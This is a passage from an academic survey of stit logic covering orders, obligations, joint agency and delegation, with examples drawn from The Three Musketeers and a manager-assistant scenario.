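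The same reply can be given for the doorway. Neither a nor b can guarantee getting through, since the other may be in the way. Each can, however, choose to head for the door. If both do, one may get through first or they may collide, but every combination of choices is now possible.

*Agents necessitating effects in newtonian time and space* (Broersen 2018) mentions "conceptual problems plaguing" independence and distinguishes an agent's powers from the opportunities that a place offers. This distinction helps to explain why the doorway looks like a counterexample. Both a and b have the power to walk through a doorway, but this one has room for only one person at a time.

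Sergot lists two reasons that others have given for independence. Ming Xu holds that an alternative counts as one of an agent's choices only if carrying it out is "exclusively up to the agent". Belnap and Perloff hold that one agent's options can depend on another's choice only if that choice is in the causal past of those options, and a simultaneous choice is not. Sergot objects that we sometimes model actions as simultaneous although they really happen one after another. The earlier action can then affect the later one, so he thinks such a model should not require independence.

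This is a reasonable point about modelling, but Sergot's own examples show how much we lose without independence. Suppose a person on a high ledge may jump, any jump is fatal, and an onlooker screams only if the person jumps. If we treat the jump and the scream as simultaneous, there are three histories: a jump with a scream, a jump without one, and neither. The onlooker's choice to scream guarantees the death, which could have been avoided. So in the dstit sense, the onlooker sees to it that the person dies, and even sees to it that the person sees to it that they die.

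These verdicts are absurd, but they would be reasonable if any scream startled the person into jumping, and that case has the same three histories. The model does not show whether the scream depends on the jump or the jump on the scream. Sergot concludes that stit logic does not represent causal dependence. This limitation matters less when independence holds, because simultaneous choices then do not depend on one another.

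Allowing some combinations of choices to have no outcome also has technical drawbacks. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes a stit model as a game form, roughly a game without payoffs, in which the players' joint action can leave more than one outcome open. This description requires every combination of choices to have an outcome. Balbiani and colleagues show that the logic of cstit with exactly two agents is a product of two copies of S5. This is the logic of a grid in which one operator ranges over rows and the other over columns, and it no longer fits if some cells are empty.

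Most logicians have kept the independence condition. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call it the central axiom of stit theory and say it can be taken to express freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. The 2024 paper *Ability and knowledge* still includes the condition in its definition of a stit model.

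Sergot also shows how to correct the ledge example without giving up independence. If the scream comes at a later moment than the jump, independence can hold at both moments. The death is already settled when the onlooker chooses whether to scream, so in the dstit sense only the person who jumped has seen to it. Sergot warns that such refinements do not solve every case, since a modeller may have good reasons to leave out the order of events. But a modeller who leaves it out and also drops independence can no longer infer from "a sees to it that p" that a had anything to do with p.

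## What giving an order brings about

Belnap and Perloff imagine that Queen Anne calls d'Artagnan to her chambers and tells him, "Retrieve my diamond tags." By the theorem of the last section, she cannot guarantee that he will see to the tags. But the order does change something. Until she spoke he was free to stay in Paris, and now he has a duty to go. Let a be the Queen, b d'Artagnan and p "the tags come back to the Queen", and let O stand for "it is obligatory that". Belnap and Perloff then describe what the Queen saw to as follows:

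[a stit: O[b stit: p]]

This avoids the contradiction in [a stit: [b stit: p]], because people can fail to meet their obligations. Belnap and Perloff read another scene from the novel in the same way. When Jussac orders Biscarat to surrender, Biscarat replies that Jussac is his commander and he must obey. Jussac has created the duty that Biscarat acknowledges, without guaranteeing the surrender.

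Belnap and Perloff hold that the point of an order is to create an obligation, and that really giving an order does create one, whatever the speaker intends. They reject John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken's earlier claim that the point of orders is "to try to get people to do things". Suppose a sergeant orders a recruit to scrub the yard, hoping that the recruit will refuse and be punished. The sergeant isn't trying to get the yard scrubbed, yet the recruit has to scrub it. A robber who says "Hand over your purse" is trying to get someone to act, but doesn't put them under any obligation. Belnap and Perloff could reply that the robber has no authority and so gives no order in the full sense. That is reasonable, but it makes authority part of what an order is, and nothing in stit logic represents authority. Tomoyuki Yamada's more cautious principle is that commands usually generate obligations.

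### Why the order can be disobeyed

Karpov (2019), in *What Ought to Be Done for Imperative Logic*, adopts Yamada's principle and works out the logic of Belnap and Perloff's formula, with astit for the speaker and dstit for the addressee. O has a semantics that Horty and Belnap had already used. Some of the histories through each moment are **ideal**, and there is always at least one:

Oq is true at m/h if and only if q is true at m/h* for every ideal history h* through m.

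A small model shows how the formula can be true. At moment w, the Queen either gives the order, which leads to m1, or says nothing, which leads to m2. At each of m1 and m2, which belong to the same instant, d'Artagnan either sets out or stays in Paris. For simplicity, the tags come back if and only if he sets out.

| Moment | History | d'Artagnan's choice | p | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m1 (order)** | h1 | sets out | true | yes |
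| **m1 (order)** | h2 | stays | false | no |
| **m2 (silence)** | h3 | sets out | true | yes |
| **m2 (silence)** | h4 | stays | false | yes |

At m1 the only ideal history is h1, on which d'Artagnan sees to it that p, so O[b dstit: p] is true. At m2 the formula is false, because h4 is ideal and he does not see to it that p on h4. The Queen's choice at w therefore guaranteed an obligation that he might not have had, which makes [a astit: O[b dstit: p]] true at m1, with w as witness and m2 as counter.

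The formula is true on h1 and also on h2, where d'Artagnan refrains from retrieving the tags. Giving an order is therefore consistent with the addressee's disobeying it, as Karpov proves, and a formula for giving orders should allow this. But Belnap and Perloff introduced the formula to interpret the sentence "Queen Anne sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamond tags", which is false if he stays in Paris. To capture that sentence, we would at least have to add that d'Artagnan sees to it that p.

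Belnap and Perloff also believed that their paper's ideas worked equally well for astit and dstit. Karpov shows that this one fails for dstit, because [a dstit: O[b dstit: p]] can never be true. It would require O[b dstit: p] to be true on some histories through a moment and false on others. But which histories are ideal depends only on the moment, so an obligation that holds on one history through a moment is settled, meaning that it holds on all of them. The assumption that obligations are settled is common in the field, and Lyon (2021), in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, makes it an axiom of deontic stit logic, the branch that deals with obligation. Using cstit for the Queen would not help, since in that sense everybody sees to whatever is settled.

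The problem is one of timing, and there is a simple remedy. When the Queen chooses at w, d'Artagnan does not yet have the obligation. Her choice guarantees that he will have it at the next moment:

[a dstit: at the next moment, O[b dstit: p]]

This is true at w if she gives the order, since the order leads to m1 and silence would have led to m2. The remedy requires a logic in which moments have successors. Logicians are still developing deontic logics of that kind, such as the one in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025).

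### Obligations and what the addressee can do

Karpov also proves that whoever receives an order is able to refrain from carrying it out:

[a astit: O[b dstit: p]] → ◇[b dstit: ¬[b dstit: p]]

If the Queen has created the obligation, d'Artagnan sees to it that p on some ideal history. He therefore has a choice that guarantees p, and p fails on some other history. On that other history, then, he refrains from seeing to it that p. This argument doesn't depend on the source of the obligation, so the result holds for every obligation to see to something.

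Philosophers disagree about which abilities an obligation requires. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalise ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can", including "ought implies refrainability". An obligation of the form O[b dstit: p] satisfies several of the others too, since b must be able to see to it that p, and p must be able to fail. It need not satisfy the version that van Berkel and Lyon call control, which requires that b could also see to it that p is false. For example, D'Artagnan can stay in Paris, but he may be unable to stop Athos from bringing back the tags.

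These requirements give a good result for orders to do what is already settled. If nothing can now stop the report from arriving, an order to have it delivered creates no obligation, which fits the assistant's reply that it's already been done. The result for the archer is worse, because an archer who is ordered to hit the target surely has to do something, yet the order cannot create an obligation to see to it that the arrow hits, since none of the archer's choices guarantees a hit.

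### Several orders, or orders with several parts

If the Queen obliges d'Artagnan to do one thing and also to do another, she obliges him to do both. Karpov proves this and shows that the converse fails. Suppose d'Artagnan already had to report to his captain, and the Queen orders him to report and fetch the tags. She creates the obligation to do both, but not the obligation to report, because he already had it.

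Karpov concludes that a child whose parent says "You ought to go to the hospital and visit your grandmother" has not received a command to go to the hospital. The proof does not support this, because it depends on an obligation that existed whatever the speaker did. If the child would otherwise have had no duty to go to the hospital, the parent created that duty as well.

The same goes for Karpov's answer to Ross's paradox. Karpov proves that someone can oblige b to post a letter without obliging b to post it or burn it, but this happens only if b had to do one or the other anyway. In the ordinary case, where b had no duties concerning the letter, the order to post it does create an obligation to post it or burn it, so the paradox remains.

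Conflicting orders are a more serious difficulty. Since there is always an ideal history, d'Artagnan cannot be obliged both to see to it that p and to see to it that p is false. Suppose the Queen can order him to bring back the tags and, at the same moment, Cardinal Richelieu can order him to make sure they never return. By the independence of agents, some history contains both orders. If each order guaranteed an obligation, d'Artagnan would have both obligations on that history, which is impossible. So at most one of them can have the power to oblige him. But people with two superiors sometimes receive incompatible orders, and both orders seem to bind them.

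Karpov's solution, based on a suggestion by Horty and Belnap, gives each agent a separate set of ideal histories. The subscript on O shows whose ideal histories it refers to. The Queen then creates O<sub>a</sub>[b dstit: p], an obligation that d'Artagnan has towards her, and the Cardinal, c, creates O<sub>c</sub>[b dstit: ¬p]. The two obligations are consistent, although d'Artagnan can't meet both.

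The subscripts also remove a result that Karpov finds unwelcome. With a single O, it is a theorem that it ought to be the case that if a has obliged b to do something, b does it. The theorem is harmless if O stands for what b ought to do all things considered, but not if every order creates an obligation, because some orders are wicked. With subscripts, b can have an obligation towards a that it would be better not to meet.

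The subscripts work less well for promises. Karpov holds that someone who makes a promise has an obligation both to the other person and to themselves, and writes a's promise to b as [a astit: O<sub>b</sub>O<sub>a</sub>[a dstit: p]]. But since obligations are settled, O<sub>b</sub>O<sub>a</sub>q is equivalent to O<sub>a</sub>q. Whether the formula is true therefore doesn't depend on who receives the promise, and a promise to b becomes the same as a promise to oneself. It would be better to join the two obligations with "and".

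### Forbidding and obliging

In another of Belnap and Perloff's examples, Madame Bonacieux sees to it that d'Artagnan does not follow her. She does this by forbidding him to follow, not by locking him up, and he obeys. So Belnap and Perloff take her to have created a prohibition, just as the Queen created an obligation.

Deontic logicians usually equate forbidding something with obliging someone not to do it. If the contents of obligations and prohibitions must be agentive, it matters where the "not" goes. Let F stand for "it is forbidden that" and s for "the horse is sold". Belnap and Perloff reject both of these equivalences:

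F[b stit: s] ↔ O[b stit: ¬s]
F[b stit: s] ↔ O¬[b stit: s]

The formula O[b stit: ¬s] demands too much, because it would oblige d'Artagnan to prevent every sale. The formula O¬[b stit: s] has a content that is not agentive, so it violates the restricted complement thesis. They conjecture that the correct equivalences are:

F[b stit: s] ↔ O[b stit: ¬[b stit: s]]
O[b stit: s] ↔ F[b stit: ¬[b stit: s]]

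To forbid people to do something is to oblige them to refrain from it, and to oblige them to do something is to forbid them to refrain. These two equivalences imply that an obligation to refrain from refraining is the same as an obligation to act. Belnap and Perloff point out that we already had reason to accept this, because refraining from refraining is equivalent to acting if there are no busy choosers.

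If we interpret O by ideal histories and use dstit, nobody is ever forbidden to do what they cannot do, since people can refrain only from what they can do. While d'Artagnan sleeps, his father's order never to sell the horse therefore forbids him nothing, which agrees with the earlier reading of "never". Belnap and Perloff keep the usual principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so, oddly, d'Artagnan is permitted to sell the horse in his sleep. This does no harm, because he can't use the permission.

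### Ideal futures and the gambling problem

So far nothing has determined which histories are ideal. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Horty assigns each history a numerical value and counts those with the highest value as ideal. On this account, "a ought to see to it that p" means "it ought to be that a sees to it that p". McNamara, in a review of Horty's book, calls this the Meinong-Chisholm reduction.

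The reduction survives a well-known objection from Peter Geach. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so it seems that if Fred ought to dance with Ginger, Ginger ought to dance with Fred. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are not equivalent, so one can be true on all the ideal histories when the other is not.

Horty thinks a different example defeats the reduction. Agent a has 5 dollars and can keep them or stake them on the toss of a coin. The only values are amounts of money:

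| a's choice | The coin would win | The coin would lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambles** | 10 | 0 |
| **Keeps the money** | 5 | 5 |

On the ideal history, *a* gambles and wins. It therefore ought to be that *a* sees to it that *a* gambles, and by the reduction *a* ought to gamble. The odds don't matter, so the conclusion would be the same if *a* had one chance in a million of winning. It would also be the same if losing were far worse, as in a version in Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) where losing has a value of −20.

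Bartha (2002), reviewing the same book, finds the example convincing but notes that it counts only a's money. If the bookmaker's money matters just as much, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha therefore suggests a case with higher stakes, such as deciding whether to allow research that could bring either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

The problem is just as serious for orders. Suppose the best possible outcome is that d'Artagnan brings back the tags, and the worst is that he dies in an ambush on the way. The reduction implies that he ought to set out, however likely the ambush is, even if the Queen says nothing. If she then orders him to set out, her order doesn't create that obligation, because he already has it.

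### Obligations from the best choices

Horty's alternative, which Horty had already defended in *Agency and obligation* (1996), compares choices instead of histories. It first divides the histories through a moment into **states**, one for each combination of choices by the other agents. One choice **weakly dominates** another if, in every state, each outcome it allows is at least as good as every outcome the other allows. It **strongly dominates** the other if the other does not also weakly dominate it. A choice is **optimal** if no alternative strongly dominates it. Then:

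a ought to see to it that p if and only if every optimal choice of a's guarantees p.

If we treat the coin as another agent, gambling is better in the state where the bet would win, and keeping the money is better in the state where it would lose. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and agent a is obligated neither to gamble nor to keep the money.

The Bochum notes explain the use of states with an example in which a student can study or slack and an administrator chooses a strict or a lenient examiner. Suppose studying is worth 6 with the strict examiner and 9 with the lenient one, while slacking is worth 2 and 7. Slacking with the lenient examiner is better than studying with the strict one, so we can't rank the choices by comparing all their outcomes at once. But studying is better than slacking with either examiner, so the student ought to study.

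This reasoning is safe only if the states do not depend on what the agent chooses. In a second example from the notes, studying is worth 4 if the student passes and 0 if not, while slacking is worth 6 if the student passes and 2 if not. If we took passing and failing as the states, slacking would dominate. But a student who studies has a 0.8 chance of passing and one who slacks has a 0.1 chance, so the expected value is 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Horty avoids the mistake by allowing only other agents' simultaneous choices as states, since by the independence of agents these don't depend on what the agent does. The independence condition, which Chellas wanted to reconsider, is therefore needed here too.

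McNamara objects that dominance yields too few obligations. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At any crossing another driver could run a red light and kill you. In that state staying at home is better, so driving does not dominate it, and you have no obligation to keep the appointment. D'Artagnan's journey has the same structure. The reduction obliged him to set out before the Queen gave her order. Under dominance, since somebody might ambush him, he has no obligation to set out even after the order, unless disobeying her is at least as bad as dying on the road.

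### What the addressee believes

Probabilities would help with both problems. According to McNamara, Horty left them out because he believed they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other people's choices. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) bring them back in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, as a measure of what the agent believes. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it. An agent has a **doxastic**, or belief-based, obligation to see to it that p if every choice with the highest expected utility guarantees p at all the moments the agent cannot tell apart.

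In the gambling example, if a believes the chance of winning is c, gambling has an expected utility of 10c and keeping the money has an expected utility of 5. So a ought to gamble if c is above one half and keep the money if c is below it. If the coin is fair, a may do either.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take their example from the film *The Verdict*. A doctor must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic that is deadly on a full stomach. The patient ate an hour before arriving at the hospital, but because of a mistake in the chart, the doctor thinks the patient's stomach is nine times as likely to be empty as full.

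| The doctor's choice | Stomach empty | Stomach full | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives the anaesthetic** | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| **Withholds it** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor has a belief-based obligation to give the anaesthetic. But since the patient's stomach is in fact full, the doctor has an objective obligation, in Horty's sense, to withhold it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also define a subjective obligation, which applies dominance to all the moments the agent cannot tell apart and ignores probabilities. Here neither choice dominates, so the doctor has no subjective obligation either way. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) shows that objective and subjective obligations differ because of what the agent knows and do not need separate scales of value.

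If orders create belief-based obligations, an order has to reach its addressee to have any effect. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that agents know about all their belief-based obligations, so a message that the assistant never opens cannot create one. The manager cannot guarantee the obligation just by sending the message if the assistant is free not to open it. Belnap and Perloff's formula would then be false of many written orders. For such orders, an objective obligation seems the better choice, since a manager can reasonably say that the assistant had to deliver the report and should have read the message.

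Belief-based obligations also require that the agent be able to meet them knowingly. An addressee who has to guess the combination of a safe has an objective obligation to open it, assuming an open safe is the best outcome. But they have no belief-based obligation to do so, because they have no choice that they know would work. This explains why we would not blame someone who guesses wrong in good faith.

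For dangerous or uncertain tasks, belief-based obligations work better than dominance. If d'Artagnan thinks an ambush is unlikely enough, then once the Queen has given her order, setting out has the highest expected utility and he is obliged to go. The archer is obliged to take careful aim, since that gives the best chance of a hit. But neither has a belief-based obligation to succeed, because neither has a choice that guarantees success. An archer who aims carefully and misses has met this obligation but has not satisfied the order to hit the target.

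## Carrying out an order by getting others to act

Like the archer, an assistant who passes a job on does not control everything the result depends on. On history h3 of the report model, a passes the report on, b works, and the report arrives, but neither alone sees to it that p. So if the order requires a to see to it that p, a has not satisfied it, though few managers who received the report would agree.

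### Acting together

On h3, a and b see to it that p together. A group's choice is the set of histories that its members' choices have in common. Here a's choice is {h3, h4} and b's is {h1, h3, h5}, so the pair's choice is {h3}. Belnap and Perloff define two kinds of joint agency for astit. For present choices, the definitions become:

- **Plain joint stit:** a group sees to it that p if its choice guarantees p and p was not already settled.
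- **Strict joint stit:** a group strictly sees to it that p if it sees to it that p in the plain sense and no smaller part of it does.

The pair strictly sees to it that p on h3. On h1, where a writes the report while b works on something else, the pair sees to it only in the plain sense, because a would have been enough. Adding people to a group that guarantees p never removes the guarantee, so plain joint stit gives b some of the credit on h1 even though b contributed nothing. Belnap and Perloff call someone like b a "mere bystander", meaning that b is not essential to any group that sees to it that p, and would reserve the name "free rider" for such people. If a and a colleague each send a copy over a reliable line, either could be left out, but neither is a free rider, since each guarantees delivery alone.

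Belnap and Perloff prove that a strict joint stit sentence is agentive for the group. This needs proof because part of the sentence denies that smaller groups see to something, and the denial of an agentive sentence need not be agentive. For present choices, the argument runs as follows. Suppose a group strictly sees to it that p on h, and let h′ be another history in the group's choice. The members of any smaller part of the group make the same choices on h′ as on h, so if they saw to it that p on h′, they would also do so on h, which contradicts the assumption. The group therefore guarantees both that p is true and that every member is needed, so an order can consistently require a group to do something with everybody's help.

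Orders to groups seldom require that every member be needed for the result. When the Queen sends her ladies-in-waiting to fetch the diamond tags from the Louvre, Belnap and Perloff think the ladies can comply even if one of them turns out not to be needed. For negative instructions, the strict reading, on which every member must be needed, would be absurd. M. de Tréville advises the four friends not to spend more than 6,000 livres in total on their equipment. If Porthos spends more than that by himself, the four have not *strictly* seen to the overspending, because the other three were not needed, so on the strict reading they would have followed the advice.

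Joint stit also separates orders that are easy to confuse. Suppose the four friends want a dead man properly buried and give orders to two servants, Planchet (b) and Fourreau (c). With p for "the man has a proper burial", they could create any of these obligations:

- O[b stit: p] ∨ O[c stit: p]: one of the two servants has a duty to see to the burial.
- O[{b, c} stit: p]: the two have a joint duty to see to it.
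- O[{b, c} stit: [b stit: p] ∨ [c stit: p]]: the two have a joint duty to make sure that one of them sees to it individually.

### When the contractor chooses later

Joint agency accounts for h3 only because a and b choose at the same instant. Suppose instead that b decides after hearing from a. At two o'clock, a can write the report, ask b to write it, or do nothing. If a asks, b decides at three whether to write the report or go fishing, and if b writes it, the report is certain to arrive by five. b cannot produce the report without a request.

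| History | What happens | p | [a dstit: p] at two | [b dstit: p] at three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k1** | a writes it | true | true | false |
| **k2** | a asks, b writes it | true | false | true |
| **k3** | a asks, b goes fishing | false | false | false |
| **k4** | a does nothing | false | false | false |

On k2, only b sees to it that p. Astit gives the same verdict at five o'clock, with b's choice at three as the witness. But a did see to something at two, namely that b would be *able* to see to the report:

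[a dstit: at three, ◇[b dstit: p]]

This is true on k2 and k3. It could have been false, because on k1 the report's arrival is already settled by three, and on k4 none of b's choices would produce a report. So by asking, a gives b an ability that b would otherwise lack. This is a real contribution, but a makes it even if b goes fishing.

The pair does not strictly see to it that p on k2. At two, the pair's choice leaves open what b will do. At three, a has only a vacuous choice, so the pair guarantees only what b guarantees alone. By the definitions, then, a is a mere bystander, which seems wrong because a arranged the outcome. Belnap and Perloff leave sequential efforts for another occasion and sometimes treat them as simultaneous when the order of events seems unimportant, but here the order affects whether a counts as a bystander.

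One solution is to compare plans instead of single choices. At two o'clock, a plans to ask b, and b plans to write the report if asked. The two plans together guarantee p, but neither does so alone. a and b are therefore strictly joint agents of the delivery when judged from two o'clock, although b is the only agent when judged from three. Both descriptions are accurate, but the manager gave the order to a at two, so the earlier standpoint seems more relevant to whether a complied.

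### Leaving someone a choice

Although a cannot guarantee that b will see to one particular thing, a can guarantee that b will see to one of two things. In Belnap and Perloff's example, Cardinal Richelieu forces the draper M. Bonacieux either to agree to spy on his wife or to return to his cell. If a is the Cardinal, b is Bonacieux, s is "Bonacieux agrees to spy" and c is "Bonacieux returns to his cell", we can write this **forced choice** as:

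[a stit: [b stit: s] ∨ [b stit: c]]

The formula can be true because the Cardinal's choice leaves open which disjunct will be true, and Bonacieux settles that later. If we use dstit, we have to add "at the next moment" before the disjunction, as with the Queen's order to d'Artagnan. The Cardinal could also add an earlier choice, in which Bonacieux either faces the executioner or goes on to choose between spying and the cell. The Cardinal would still be responsible for the predicament, although Bonacieux would have made two choices of his own.

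But forcing the choice does not amount to getting Bonacieux to spy, since the formula is also true if he goes back to his cell. It is different if *every* option left to b brings about what a was told to bring about. Suppose a finishes the report and schedules it to go to the client at four by e-mail, unless b switches it to fax. Nobody can cancel it. Let e be "the report arrives by e-mail" and f be "the report arrives by fax":

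- By scheduling the report, a guarantees that b will see to it that e or see to it that f.
- Both e and f imply p, so a guarantees p.
- Before a scheduled the report, p could have failed, so a sees to it that p.
- By the time b chooses, p is settled, so b does not see to it that p. If b leaves the setting alone, b sees to it that e, and b sees to it that f by switching it.

So a has satisfied the order, and b has settled only how the report arrives. If b could also cancel the report, the second step would fail and a would no longer see to it that p, even if b never thought of cancelling. People who work for others can nearly always decline or give up, so few delegated jobs meet this condition.

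### Making another person's act likely

Belnap and Perloff also consider cases in which one person makes another's act very likely. Kitty, a maid in the novel, behaves so provocatively that d'Artagnan seduces her. She cannot guarantee that he will, but she can guarantee that he probably will:

[a stit: it is highly probable that [b dstit: p]]

They advise against building the probability into the meaning of "sees to it that", because people sometimes guarantee things and a separate operator keeps the two ideas distinct. They also warn that objective probabilities belong to small, local events, not to whole moments, so they offer the formula only as an illustration.

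Lorini and Sartor explain what might make another's act likely. They assume that at every moment each agent has at least one *preferred* choice, meaning one that agrees with the agent's own preferences among the available choices. One agent influences another by changing the options, or the rewards and penalties attached to them, so that the other now prefers to act in a certain way. They define "a influences b to make p true" as:

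[a cstit: at the next moment, if b makes a preferred choice, then [b dstit: p]]

In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and b likes apples best and pears least. If a eats the apple, b's only preferred choice is the banana, so a has influenced b to eat it. *Strong* influence also requires that a had another option after which b's preferred choices would not have led to the same result. The example meets this condition because b would have preferred the apple if a had eaten the pear.

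The same definition applies to the contractor. Suppose b prefers fishing to working for nothing, but prefers working for a good fee to fishing. By offering the fee, a strongly influences b to write the report. In Lorini and Sartor's account, preferences are not moral standards, so a bribe or a threat can influence someone just as a fee can, whether or not it is acceptable.

The definition implies that nobody can influence two people to bring about conflicting results. Each would have a preferred choice that ensures their result, and by the independence of agents they could make those choices together. Both results would then hold, which is impossible. This is too strict for the everyday sense of influence, since people do encourage both sides of a contest. Lorini and Sartor's operator doesn't capture such encouragement because it covers only preferred choices that are sure to succeed.

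*A Study of Agent Influence in Nested Agent Interactions* objects that readings based on obligations or sanctions are of no use for simple agents with limited abilities, which may lack preferences or be unable to understand a duty. It adds operators for "leads to" and "may lead to", which depend only on observing what follows an agent's behaviour.

### How much the addressee has to contribute

Agent a can create an obligation, force a choice, raise a probability or influence b's preferences even if b then does nothing. For example, offering b a good fee influences b, in Lorini and Sartor's sense, even if b goes fishing against b's own preferences. So none of the formulas for these actions can be the whole content of an order to get the report delivered. The content must also include p, which makes it a conjunction that is only partly agentive, as in the archer example.

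The archer's case suggested that an agent satisfies an order to bring about p if p comes about and the agent could have made another choice that would have given p a lower chance. Once other people are involved, this condition is too easy to meet. The assistant who went home ill could have phoned the helpful colleague to call the work off, which would have lowered the chance of a delivery. Under this condition, the assistant would therefore have satisfied the order merely by going home.

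We can avoid this by comparing a's choice with doing nothing. On this **contribution condition**, a satisfies an order to bring about p if p comes about and either:

- a saw to it that p, or
- a's choice gave a better chance than doing nothing would have to the way in which p actually came about.

The archer who shoots and hits the target satisfies the second clause, as does the assistant whose contractor delivers the report. A guard who keeps a gate shut by leaving it locked satisfies the first clause without doing anything. The ill assistant satisfies neither. Because of the words "the way in which p actually came about", an assistant does not qualify if they ask b for a report, b goes fishing instead, and a colleague delivers one unasked. The request made it more likely that b would deliver a report, but not that the colleague would.

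The condition requires more than stit logic provides. Nothing in a stit model marks one choice as "doing nothing", so we need something like von Wright's comparison with what would have happened without interference. We also need some account of causes to distinguish the ways an outcome can come about.

### Responsibility for another person's free act

One could object that this overstates the difference between acting and getting others to act. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that people can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does simply because they intentionally created the conditions that caused it, even if they did not threaten, deceive or authorise the other person.

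The argument compares two cases. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will take revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. In the second case, Stringer himself shoots Mouzone, again with a 0.8 chance of success.

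According to Blomberg, we are responsible in the most basic way only for what we control directly, such as moving a finger or speaking. That responsibility extends to a result if our act causes it in roughly the way we intended and foresaw. Stringer is therefore responsible for the death in the same way in both cases, though his act causes it through a bullet in one and through Omar's decision in the other. Omar is also fully to blame, so neither is solely to blame.

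Blomberg's argument is compatible with the theorem that one agent cannot see to it that another sees to something, even though the theorem implies that Stringer did not see to it that Omar killed Mouzone. In stit logic, Stringer does not see to it that Mouzone dies in either of Blomberg's cases, because with a 0.8 chance of success he does not guarantee the death even by shooting. Blomberg also does not claim that Stringer killed Mouzone in the first case, since who did something and who is responsible for it are separate questions. The argument does, if it is right, count against inferring from the theorem that people are not responsible for what they get others to do.

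Some philosophers reply that a free go-between makes the connection too fragile, because many small changes could have led Omar to act differently. Blomberg answers that the connection is not always fragile, and that agreements and hierarchies of authority usually make other people's acts reliable. This is especially relevant to orders, since a manager's assistant often works through such relationships. Also, a murderer who uses an absurdly complicated machine is no less responsible just because the machine could easily have failed.

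The contribution condition fits Blomberg's comparison. If a gang leader had ordered Stringer to get Mouzone killed, Stringer would have satisfied the order in both cases, but he would have satisfied an order to shoot Mouzone in person only in the second.

In a related debate, Saba Bazargan-Forward holds that people who decide what others will carry out can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of the others' actions. Blomberg (2024) argues in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* that this accountability, too, is a matter of what people cause.

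### A logic of delegated responsibility

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, build responsibility into their operators. Following Hamblin's distinction between states and deeds, they write S<sub>a</sub>p for "a is responsible for achieving the state p" and T<sub>a</sub>r for "a is responsible for the action r being done". T<sub>a</sub>r leaves open who does r. To specify that a does it personally, they write T<sub>a</sub>r<sup>a</sup>.

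Unlike stit operators for different agents, these can be nested without contradiction. Norman and Reed adopt two versions of Chellas's principle that whoever acts through another acts personally:

S<sub>a</sub>S<sub>b</sub>p → S<sub>a</sub>p
S<sub>a</sub>T<sub>b</sub>r → T<sub>a</sub>r

Their main example closely resembles the manager's order. Agent a has a duty to get a report submitted but lacks the resources to do it, and so orders b, over whom a has authority, to see to it. Let r be the submission of the report. If b carries out the order, a further rule gives S<sub>a</sub>T<sub>b</sub>r, meaning that a is responsible for b's being responsible for r. Then T<sub>b</sub>r follows by the success principle, and T<sub>a</sub>r by the second principle above. So a has met the original duty. The same reasoning applies if b passes the job on to a third person.

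Carrying out an order here means what Hamblin called satisfying it *wholeheartedly*. From the time the order is given, the addressee must always have at least a partial plan that would satisfy it, and must act on that plan. An order is not carried out in this sense if the result came about by accident or would have come about anyway. The assistant who went home ill therefore did not satisfy the order wholeheartedly, even though the report arrived.

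Delegating over time makes it less clear what the delegator is responsible for. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and kills his family. With F for "at some point in a possible future", they compare two principles:

S<sub>a</sub>FS<sub>b</sub>p → S<sub>a</sub>Fp
S<sub>a</sub>FS<sub>b</sub>p → FS<sub>a</sub>p

On the first reading, the consultant is responsible for the possibility that the family is killed, which suits a charge of negligence. On the second, the consultant may be responsible for the killing itself, which would support a much more serious charge. Norman and Reed accept the first reading and advise against the second. The first is close to what stit logic implies about k2 and k3, where a's request gives b the ability to see to the report.

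Their semantics simply assigns to each agent, in each situation, the things that agent is responsible for. They have to add the principles of delegation as axioms, whose only support is an appeal to law and common sense. But unlike Chellas's principle in stit logic, these axioms apply to cases that can occur.

Norman and Reed's treatment of orders to groups allows delegation even when the order does not mention it. If Alice and John are told that at least one of them must prepare a presentation, Norman and Reed make *each* of them responsible for ensuring that at least one of them does. Alice can therefore comply by making sure that John prepares it, but she cannot just assume that he will.

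### Handing over control, and helping

In other logics, delegating changes what agents are able to do. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, describe the world by true-or-false variables, each controlled by exactly one agent. The basic action is for one agent to give control of a variable to another, which does not change the variable's value. If a gives b control over whether the report is delivered, this does not deliver the report, and a can no longer deliver it. They call power over other agents' powers "second-order control". Their model fits someone who hands a job over completely, but not a manager who can still step in.

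*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) combines control with attempts. If an agent controls a fact and attempts to change it, the fact changes at the next step. Agents can also control one another's attempts. In one example, agent a controls the heating in a room, agent b controls the window, and a has authority over b. The logic represents this authority as a's control over whether b attempts to change the window. At first the heating is off and the window is open. Agent a turns on the heating and, at the same time, gets b to adopt the aim of changing the window. One step later the heating is on, and one step after that the window is closed.

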